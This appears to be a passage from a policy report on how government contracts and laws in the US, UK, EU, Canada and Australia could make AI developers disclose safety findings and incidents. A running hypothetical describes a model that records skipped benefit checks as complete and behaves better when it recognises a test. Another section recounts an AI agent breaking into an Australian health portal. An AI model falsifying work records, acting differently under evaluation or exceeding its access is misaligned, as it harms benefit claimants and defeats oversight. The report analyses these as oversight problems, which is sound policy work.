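Banks and Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 too late for it to be in either version, so it could enter the act only through these negotiations. Banks has described bipartisan language in the act that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats, according to the summary of an undated Fox clip, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. No section heading in the acquisition title of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), mentions such a duty, and the committee's summary does not list one among the AI provisions. Banks may have meant a less obvious section, or text that he hoped to add during the negotiations.

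In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a weaker measure, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have the Secretary issue guidance within 180 days on staff vetting, access controls and monitoring, then assess the risks and report to Congress by 1 July 2028. The guidance would be voluntary, and contractors would not have to report anything. The amendment has no spending threshold and covers any contractor that builds, maintains or runs AI for the Pentagon and has access to the systems or related technical information. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. S. 5601 also provides for voluntary guidance, so negotiators could keep that part and drop the compulsory reports.

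A Pentagon system for recording AI incidents has a better chance, because a House subcommittee and the Senate Armed Services Committee both proposed one. The subcommittee's draft would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. It would cover much more than security breaches, counting as an incident any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails or performs materially worse, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Senate committee wants a central repository for incident reports, as part of a law on how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons and AI.

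Wiley thought the House draft was unclear about who would have to report. If the duty applied only to Pentagon staff, the programme would collect the failures that users notice and miss those that only the developer knows about. Adding one sentence that requires vendors to report to the programme would achieve much of what Gillibrand wants without a separate bill.

S. 4656 and S. 5601 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless negotiators add them to the act. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting, according to Legal 500. If Gillibrand reintroduced either bill, she would do so as a member of the majority.

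### The example finding under S. 5601

S. 5601 covers only the Pentagon's suppliers, so suppose again that a defence office uses the model to check claims for military benefits. The developer has $150 million in Pentagon contracts and has spent several billion dollars on AI research, so the bill would require it to report.

The incident would probably not require a 72-hour notice, because lost benefit payments are not an acute national security risk and nobody broke into the model or tampered with it. The seven-day notice fits better if the regulations treat false records as concerning behaviour. On a closed network, the seven days would probably begin only if the defence office told the developer about the problem.

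The developer does know the result, because its own researchers found that the model skips more checks when it does not recognise a test. Skipping a check is hard to describe as evading safeguards, which usually means limits on the model itself, and it is more an omission than an autonomous action. The Pentagon would have to rely on the vague category of other concerning behaviours, and the developer might reply that the flaw has nothing to do with its security practices. The Pentagon would have a stronger case under S. 4656, because that bill names deceptive behaviour and a false record of completed work is a fairly clear example.

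The certificate would give the government a second chance to obtain the result. Suppose the developer certified its reports on 1 March and its researchers confirmed the result on 11 March. If the company recognised at once that the result was material, it would have to report it by 18 March. If it decided the result was immaterial, it would have to reconsider by 30 May, when someone at the company would have to certify that the reports were still complete. That person might be less willing than the researchers' managers to call the result immaterial.

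The developer could keep the training method secret. S. 5601 would cover security practices, incidents and behaviour, but not techniques that make a model's records more honest. Under S. 4656, a report would have to include any actions taken to fix the problem, but a statement that the developer had retrained the model would probably be enough.

A developer that refused to submit reports with its bid would probably not win the contract. Refusing after signing would probably be a breach, and a knowingly false certificate could bring penalties under the general law on false statements. If the developer did report the result to the Pentagon, a civilian benefits agency running the same model would have no right to see it and could go on trusting records that the Pentagon had reason to doubt.

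## Proposals to make contracts depend on safety testing

Gillibrand's bills would make defence contractors tell the Pentagon what they already know about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposed that the government test frontier models itself and refuse contracts to developers that do not pass. Officials would then not have to rely on vendors' honesty, but they would have results only for the dangers they chose to test. The proposal builds on testing that the largest developers already accept voluntarily.

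### What developers have agreed to voluntarily

CAISI tests models under agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). CAISI said it would evaluate models before release and carry out "targeted research" on their capabilities and on AI security. The government therefore gets access to the models and the results of its own tests. Public accounts of the agreements mention no duty on developers to share their own researchers' findings, and under no known rule would a developer lose its contracts if it stopped cooperating.

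President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement. According to MeriTalk, it told agencies to write a framework for early government access, under which a developer can let officials examine some of its most advanced models for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives them. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

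The government might not share what it learns from this access. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must run a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. After press reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. CAISI had previously published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered their security flaws.

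The framework is also secret. The White House finalised it in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, asked the President to publish it. The signatories, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepted that some details might need protection, but not that the framework's standards and structure did.

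The arrangement may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Companies also have an interest in staying on good terms with the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August technology firms were suggesting ways for federal contracts to continue while the White House worked with them on safety measures.

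On 29 September the President and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) listed internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the commitments. None of these requires the companies to send safety findings to the government, though an auditor might see findings that no official has seen. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable.

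Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, first met in October and assigned Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). S. 4656 would also send contractors' reports to Michael's office at the Pentagon.

### Contracts that depend on a "greenlight"

ARI's president, Brad Carson, sent his proposal to President Trump on 11 May, three weeks before the June order. At the time, the White House was deciding how to respond to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier.

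Carson wanted the review to cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Affiliates would count together, so a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up. Carson preferred to define the companies instead of the models because a system's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around the model, and a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date. He also wanted to spare small developers.

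The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggested that the administration also consider deceptive behaviour, subversion of human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research and manipulation. CAISI would at least advise on the tests, and the Energy Department's national laboratories might help.

He proposed three ways to enforce the review quickly:

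- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, and CAISI would develop the tests, benchmarks and formats for disclosure;
- agencies would make federal contracts conditional on a developer's having completed the evaluation and received "a greenlight for release";
- developers would report to the government on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act.

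The government would thus learn about models from both tests and reports, but only the tests would be tied to purchasing. Carson also asked for incident reporting to cover unreleased models too, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos before its general release. He recommended a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous material. Under the June order, by contrast, the cyber assessments are classified.

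Carson did not say in the letter who would issue the greenlight, how long the review could take, or whether a developer could appeal. It is also unclear whether failing the review would bar only that model or everything the company sells. A contracting officer would need answers to all of these questions. Godoy (2026) reports in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that companies would have to pass to be eligible for contracts, which suggests a ban on the whole company. That would put more pressure on developers, but an agency might lose an older model that had passed because a newer one had failed.

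The pressure this threat creates depends on the size of a company's federal sales. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, 4% of it from federal agencies. Losing those contracts would cost it $20 million a year. That might be enough to make it submit to a test, but probably not to make it cancel a model that it expected to bring in several times as much from other customers. Carson seems to have recognised this limit, since he also asked for reports under the Defense Production Act and for Congress to create an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties.

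Carson suggested that reviewers from a government body step aside when that body is in litigation or a contract dispute with the company under review. This conflict-of-interest rule could matter more after the June order, which puts the NSA's director in charge of sharing the results. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which is still in court with Anthropic, so a strict version of the rule could stop the NSA from reviewing Claude.

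### ARI's move from purchasing to legislation

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) outlines a federal law that would give covered developers the same duties whether or not they sold anything to the government. ARI narrowed coverage to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. The May letter had argued that spending was a better measure than computing power. ARI now used both, but conceded that the computing threshold would need regular review.

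Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' safety practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions.

The blueprint's main disclosure duty concerns the use of AI to build AI. Developers would file a report each quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI adapted this from public companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each report would include measurements that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of that research that people had reviewed. The reports would be confidential. Developers would publish summaries only in the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight,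 and the government would publish combined figures each year.

ARI also proposed that no developer should face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". The reporting section of S. 4656 has no such protection.

In October ARI proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The August disclosure duty covers the same subject. It is unclear whether the October version relies on purchasing, but a general legal duty seems more likely. That month ARI also criticised a draft bill from Anthropic for letting companies write their own standards and giving the government too little power to test and inspect (Exame, *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas*, 2026). A contract condition would not address that criticism, because it would not bind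 companies without federal contracts.

Other proposals from the autumn rely on general law. Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their most powerful models and be open with the public about the findings, a spokesperson told AFP. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wants developers to disclose material safety risks and report serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release or after a substantial modification. The incoming Democratic majorities' AI agenda was still unclear on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

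### The contract terms in S. 4495

An earlier bill used purchasing much more directly. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the substitute text of S. 4495, the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*, in 2024. It would have required each agency to test a high-risk system in a real-world setting before deploying it. It would also have barred agencies from buying AI for high-risk uses, including decisions about access to social services, unless the contract contained certain terms:

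- disclosure of the system's intended purpose and potential risks;
- notice to the agency of any "adverse outcome", with an explanation of the cause and the data directly connected to it;
- the agency's right to consider suspending the system if the risks outweighed the benefits;
- use of the latest version of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, by the developer as well as the company operating the system;
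- continuing evaluation and testing;
- documentation at the agency's request.

The documentation could include the types of training data, known limitations, the methods used to evaluate performance, and evidence that the company had managed safety risks. Companies would have had to update it when the information changed materially. M-24-18 took a similar approach that September but, unlike Peters's text, set a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents.

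Peters also proposed requiring agencies and vendors to tell each other promptly when either first learned of an adverse outcome. OMB would then have had to ensure that agencies shared the information with one another as appropriate. The agency's duty to tell the vendor would have suited the Pentagon's closed networks, although an agency head could have waived it.

The bill would have given vendors fairly strong protection. An agency could have used the documents only to judge whether the system met its needs and the bill's requirements, and to identify harms to rights or safety, cyber threats and security vulnerabilities. The agency probably couldn't have shared a developer's evaluation methods with a competitor. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so no vendor had to decide whether to accept the terms.

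### Proposals that would reach research methods

No public proposal appears to make federal contracts depend on whether a developer shares its safety research or methods. S. 4495 came closest, because it would have required documents describing evaluation methods and any techniques used to reduce problems arising from training data. However, a description written for a purchasing agency would rarely be detailed enough for another developer to repeat the work.

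The broader proposals do not fill this gap either. ARI's public catalogue would explain how the government tests models but not how developers fix them. The American AI Security Act would require information about training, which might include a safety technique, but that information would go to the NSA. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, asks companies to report publicly how far they have automated their research. That would help outsiders judge the pace of progress but would not give them the results of safety research.

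The gap probably exists partly because a testing requirement is meant to support a decision to buy. The purchasing official needs to know whether the model passed, and the training technique behind the result matters only if the official doubts the test. A government that wanted safety methods to spread among developers would have to ask for those methods separately.

ARI's August blueprint offers an indirect way to obtain safety research. The regulator would draw on developers' published research when updating the minimum standards, so a developer that demonstrated a stronger safety measure could prompt a stricter standard for everyone. Other companies would then have to match the result, although they would not necessarily learn how the first one achieved it. A developer might welcome a rule that its rivals would struggle to meet, or it might withhold its findings to avoid raising the standard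 for itself.

### Cost, delay and the government's ability to test

The main drawback of a pre-release review for developers is delay. The June order allows the government up to 30 days, and the American AI Security Act would allow 30 more. For the developer with $20 million in annual federal sales, a 30-day delay to those sales alone would hold up about $1.6 million, a small amount compared with $100 million in training costs. The delay would cost much more if the greenlight also applied to release to other customers, as Carson's wording suggests. Gottheimer and Lawler would let developers deploy a model if the government misses its deadline. This would protect companies from slow reviews, but it would also let untested models through when reviewers were busiest.

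The government may not have enough people to do this work. In August, ARI itself thought the government probably could not keep up with continuously examining every developer and every risk as both grew in number. It proposed adding accredited private testers, but only after the government had certified that they were capable, and officials would permanently do a share of the examinations. Gottheimer doubts that outside organisations can replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. IFP proposes funding CAISI with at least $84 million a year. Without some increase in capacity, a contract condition could leave agencies waiting for approvals that nobody has time to issue.

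Carson's thresholds exclude small developers from his test, but a secret test might still hurt them. ARI and its co-signatories warned in September that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Smaller companies made a similar complaint in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Publishing the criteria would help with this problem. A small integrator could also lose a federal sale if the frontier model inside its product failed the test. In that case, the government could let the integrator replace the model without bidding again.

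Some critics object to approval itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argued that a condition limited to cyber weapons could later become a demand that models agree with federal policy. This is a serious objection, because M-26-04 already makes contracts depend on "ideological neutrality". ARI wants Congress to write the risk categories into law. That would make such a change harder but still possible, because ARI's blueprint would let regulators add categories. The James Madison Institute prefers to keep CAISI's testing voluntary.

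A test can also lead developers to make their models less useful. U.S. senators warned in an August 2026 letter that developers might overcorrect to satisfy a "black-box" process, and that buyers might then turn to Chinese models. They cited a frontier model whose refusals made it hard to use for digital forensics and security incident response. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have a similar reason to make its model refuse more. Federal agencies are unlikely to switch to Chinese models, and Gottheimer has introduced a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. But agencies would still have to work with the added refusals.

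### The example finding under these proposals

ARI's first tests, on cyberattacks and weapons, would not cover whether a model skips eligibility checks. If the review later included deceptive behaviour, CAISI might give the model lists of checks like those in the example and measure how often it recorded a skipped check as complete.

The developer's result would help CAISI interpret the score. If the model recognised half of CAISI's runs as tests, its rates of 1 and 8 skipped checks in 100 would average 4.5, a little over half the rate in live use. CAISI could approve the model on that misleading average unless it knew from the developer's result to separate out the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed recognition. A developer waiting for a greenlight would have a financial reason not to mention the result, so the condition would need a rule requiring developers to disclose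 known reasons why a test might understate a problem. Carson's letter has no such rule, though the "disclosure formats" Carson asks CAISI to develop could include one.

S. 4495 would have required a report of the incident, because the bill's definition of an adverse outcome included the wrongful denial of a benefit or payment. The duty to report began with whoever noticed first, so the developer's engineer would have triggered it. The report would have had to explain the cause. An honest explanation would have had to mention that the model skips checks, and might well have disclosed the test results too.

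S. 4495 was weaker on written documentation. It required the "deployer", the body that operates the system, to submit documentation only if the deployer was not the agency. The benefits agency runs the model itself, so it would have had to request documents under a separate contract term and know what to ask for.

The developer could keep its training method private under ARI's May letter, the accord and the existing CAISI agreements. The American AI Security Act might require it to disclose part of the method. If the developer retrained the model with the new method and the law counted this as a substantial modification, it would have to give the NSA information about the training before deploying the new version. The NSA would then have a description of a technique for making models keep honest records, but would be reviewing the model mainly for its ability to help with cyberattacks and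 weapons.

If the developer refused ARI's test, it would lose the benefits contract and any other federal work the condition covered. The agency would keep its unreliable older version only if the condition spared existing contracts. Either way, the agency would not learn why the records were wrong.

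## Purchasing terms in the United Kingdom, the European Union and other allies

Governments outside the United States buy from the same few frontier developers but have less bargaining power, since each spends far less on AI than the US government does. Britain gets access to safety research through voluntary agreements that it keeps separate from purchasing. The European Union has model contract terms that call for test documentation, but public buyers don't have to use them. Australia is planning a general law because an OpenAI agent broke into one of its health portals in June 2026 in circumstances that a purchasing clause would not have covered.

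### Britain's memoranda with three developers

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These memoranda record what the parties intend to do, but they are voluntary and not legally binding, and none of them is a purchase.

Each memorandum also covers work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and the nearest British equivalent of CAISI. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agreed to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses weaker wording. The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing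 technical information with AISI, and the parties may explore joint safety research.

Google DeepMind made the most specific offer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models, do joint research on safety and security, and exchange more technical information. The topics for that exchange include signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and emerging security risks. A developer could cover these topics in detail without mentioning that its model falsifies records. AISI would be more likely to learn of such a flaw from the joint research or its own tests.

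DSIT kept this cooperation separate from its purchasing decisions. Taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition for government work, and neither side has to pursue a commercial agreement. This protects rival bidders, but it also means that DSIT can't reward a developer for sharing its findings, or penalise one that stops, when it awards contracts.

Safety cooperation and purchasing are less separate in practice, because the memoranda also cover possible sales. Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI and DSIT discussed uses in justice, defence and education. A company that hopes to win this work has a reason to cooperate with AISI, even if buyers are not allowed to count that cooperation when they judge bids.

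DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic described the project as building on its February memorandum. Any contract for the assistant could include terms that the memorandum lacks, such as a binding duty to report failures.

### The DeepMind research agreement

DeepMind announced a second memorandum, with AISI itself, on the day DSIT published the first. According to Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, the company will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the institute, and the two will publish joint reports. The reports will cover how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), models' social and emotional effects on users, and AI's effects on the economy.

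This is closer to sharing safety methods than anything in the US contract terms. AISI's researchers can judge a new technique, and joint publications would bring it to other developers. DeepMind's earlier work with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a paper about monitoring chains of thought is some evidence that such cooperation produces research.

However, DeepMind decides what to bring to the partnership. Isaac and Larter both work for the company and were announcing plans, so their post is weak evidence of how much it will share. They mention no penalty for withholding information. A developer might publish a monitoring technique with AISI but withhold an embarrassing result from its best-selling model.

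### Disclosure when British departments buy

Procurement Policy Note 017, the British government's February 2025 guidance on AI in purchasing, gives departments sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A department can learn from the answers whether AI is involved, which is useful when the contract is for something else, such as running a call centre, but it learns little about how often the AI fails.

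The UK government's non-binding *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* includes plans for defence, under which the government and Cohere, a Canadian developer, would exchange good practice on the "ambitious, safe, and responsible adoption of AI". NATO's 2021 AI strategy committed its members to principles that include reliability and traceability. These principles govern how the allies use AI, and a defence ministry would have to write them into its contracts before they could bind a supplier.

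### The European Union's model clauses

The EU's model clauses for buying AI are ready-made contract terms that public bodies may choose to use. A network of public buyers and experts drafted them with the European Commission's support, partly from terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Buyers must attach either version to a larger contract, because the clauses leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the parties.

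The full version follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. The supplier must:

- identify and manage the system's risks, and test it;
- hand over technical documentation and instructions along with the system;
- make the system keep automatic logs;
- meet the accuracy levels set out in an annex to the contract;
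- cooperate with the buyer's audits;
- correct the system, and inform the buyer, if the supplier has reason to think that it does not comply.

The last duty is the most useful for obtaining safety findings because the supplier's own knowledge of a problem triggers it, whereas under the Pentagon's 15-day procedure the buyer has to notice the problem first. The lighter version omits some requirements of the high-risk regime, such as the formal conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's standards.

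The clauses bind whoever signs the contract, so a buyer that deals with an integrator would also need terms that pass the obligations on to the model's developer. The information goes to the buyer, and a town council may have nobody who can interpret a long technical file.

### Canada's right to test

Canada's main demand is in a rule for departments, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. A department that uses a proprietary system must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside reviewers audit it. Like GSA's clause, the directive helps officials produce their own test results but does not give them the developer's results. Canada also keeps a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, which mainly speeds up purchases.

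### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on the company's instructions. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

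OpenAI found the breach later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The email went to an address for public reports of security problems, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

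A 72-hour limit like the one in M-24-18 would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. But it would not have prevented the nine-day delay inside the government. A reporting duty also needs a named recipient who will recognise a serious report and pass it on.

A purchasing clause would probably not have helped. The agent was a non-public model doing an internet research task for OpenAI, and it was not providing a service to the agency it broke into. GSA's clause covers incidents that affect a model used in the contract, so the same clause in an Australian contract would not have applied. Gillibrand's S. 4656 would apply to an internal model like this one, but only if its developer had a defence contract.

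### What Australia asked of OpenAI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", criticised the delay and commissioned a review. In the *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for recommendations on AI companies' duties to notify the government and share information during incidents. Five days later, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

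In October, an Australian parliamentary committee went further and advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies "to report safety findings and incidents", according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could report results that a company would prefer to keep private, and the company would not decide whether a result was material. However, most leading developers are American, and Australia may struggle to make them admit the experts.

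The committee also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train them in Australia. This would work much like a purchasing condition, with permission to train taking the place of a contract. The condition would give Australia little leverage over a developer that can easily train elsewhere.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents. He also said that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon was apologising at the time and had good reason to sound cooperative, but a large developer's public support for mandatory reporting still weakens the argument that it would drive suppliers away.

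### The planned Australian law

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included "mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The third recommendation, however, is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. The government has nevertheless announced that it will legislate and plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

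According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the law would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
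- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet said which companies or models the duties would cover, or when they would start.

Australia would enforce these duties through access to its whole market, which should give it more leverage than its own purchases would. The duties would still be better at obtaining incident reports than research. A company could evaluate its models privately, publish a general framework and notify the government of each incident without sharing test results or training methods. The government would get results mainly through independent evaluations, which officials said the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people able to do this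 work would come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The review's fourth recommendation, that the government explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, might do more to encourage candour. The protections would be similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Piper Alderman pointed out that the government's announcement of the law did not mention the idea. Ministers are also considering criminal penalties for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models, and I think a developer facing those penalties would want the protections settled before it reported a near miss.

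Australia asks for less in its existing agreements. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic has no legal effect and gives the company no preference in purchasing. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that agencies can put in their contracts. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed that their two AI institutes would share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practices, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). A finding that a developer gives AISI in London might therefore help evaluators in Canberra, if the developer lets AISI share it.

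### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Results | Methods | Incidents | Recipient | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DSIT's three memoranda** | Possible through research with AISI | Possible through research with AISI | No reporting duty | AISI and DSIT | No |
| **DeepMind's research agreement with AISI** | Data and ideas that DeepMind chooses to share | Joint research and publications | Not among the announced plans | AISI, and the public through joint reports | DeepMind mentions no penalty |
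| **EU clauses, high-risk version** | Test documentation and agreed accuracy levels | No duty to share a reusable method | Supplier must report failures to comply | The public buyer | Yes, if the buyer puts them in the contract |
| **Canada's directive** | The department's own tests | None | Depends on the department's monitoring | The department and its auditors | On departments |
| **Australia's planned law** | Independent evaluation | None listed | Rapid notification | The government | Not yet law |

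### The example finding under the EU clauses

The EU's high-risk clauses are the strongest of these terms for the benefits agency example, if the agency is in an EU country and has included the clauses in its contract.

When the developer's engineer finds skipped checks recorded as complete, the developer has good reason to think the system does not comply, and the EU duty requires the developer to correct the fault and tell the agency. That duty covers any failure to meet the agreed requirements, so the dispute over "integrity" under GSA's clause would not arise.

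Whether the agency also learns the result depends on what the accuracy annex measures. If the contract allows at most 2 skipped checks in 100, the developer knows that the system, which skips 8 in live use, will exceed the limit, and it must tell the agency. But the developer might promise in the annex only that 95% of final decisions will be correct. If 8 cases in 100 include a skipped check, and a quarter of those end in a wrong decision, 98% of decisions are still correct. The developer could then argue that it had met the accuracy target, and the agency would need to rely on the developer's duties on risk management or logs.

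Retraining the model counts as correcting it. The agency would receive the new version and updated documents, but the developer would keep the training method rather than give the agency instructions another company could use. If the developer refused to report or fix the fault, it would breach the contract. The clauses do not settle liability, so the consequences would depend on the rest of the contract.

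The method has a better chance of reaching other developers under an agreement like DeepMind's. The result in the example came from reading the model's written reasoning, and monitoring such reasoning is one of the subjects DeepMind and AISI plan to study together. AISI could check whether the training had made the model more honest, and other companies could learn the method from a joint report. But AISI could not stop the developer from keeping the method to itself.

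## Cybersecurity clauses that already make vendors disclose

Australia plans to make AI companies report incidents by law, but the Pentagon has used a contract clause to make its suppliers report attacks on their networks for about a decade. Civilian agencies began a lighter scheme in 2022, when OMB told them to collect signed statements from software vendors about how they build their products. The Pentagon's clause is still in force, but OMB withdrew the civilian requirement in January 2026. Neither was written with AI in mind, but both show how vendors and officials behave when a contract requires vendors to disclose unwelcome information.

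### The Pentagon's 72-hour clause

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. It applies mainly to contractors whose own unclassified systems hold "covered defense information", which is sensitive material, such as technical drawings, that a contractor receives or creates for its defence work. It also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide support the government has designated as critical to military operations.

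A cyber incident is an action taken through a computer network that compromises a system or the information on it, or has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. The contractor must report an incident through a Pentagon website within 72 hours of discovering it. Because a potential effect is enough, the contractor can't wait until it is sure that someone stole something. By contrast, the 72 hours in GSA's AI clause start only when the contractor has actual knowledge of a violation.

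The contractor must also:

- review which computers, accounts and data the incident compromised;
- send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, and not to the contracting officer;
- keep copies of the affected systems and its network records for at least 90 days after the report, in case the department wants them;
- give the department access to further information or equipment if it needs them for a forensic analysis.

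These duties let the government's specialists examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on the contractor's account.

The clause flows down to subcontractors that handle covered defense information, including those that sell commercial products. A subcontractor reports directly to the Pentagon and has to give the company above it only the report number the Pentagon assigns. It can therefore tell the government about a failure without showing its customer the details.

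The Pentagon's final rule in the Federal Register (2016) exempts purchases that consist solely of commercial off-the-shelf items. A standard chatbot subscription might be exempt.

### Who may see a report

Under the clause, the report counts as information created by or for the Pentagon, which may release it outside the department for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal restrictions. Stricter limits apply to material that the contractor already had, such as copies of its disks. The Pentagon may share that material with organisations whose missions the information may affect, with those that could help diagnose or stop an attack, and with investigators. It may also share the material for national security purposes, including with other defence companies in its information-sharing programme.

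The department must protect trade secrets and anything that identifies the contractor, and must keep such details to a minimum in any release. Another defence company could therefore learn how the intruders got in without learning whose network they entered. The clause permits such warnings but does not require them. Even so, no AI term in force gives the government as clear a way to warn one vendor about another's failure.

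### From self-assessment to certification

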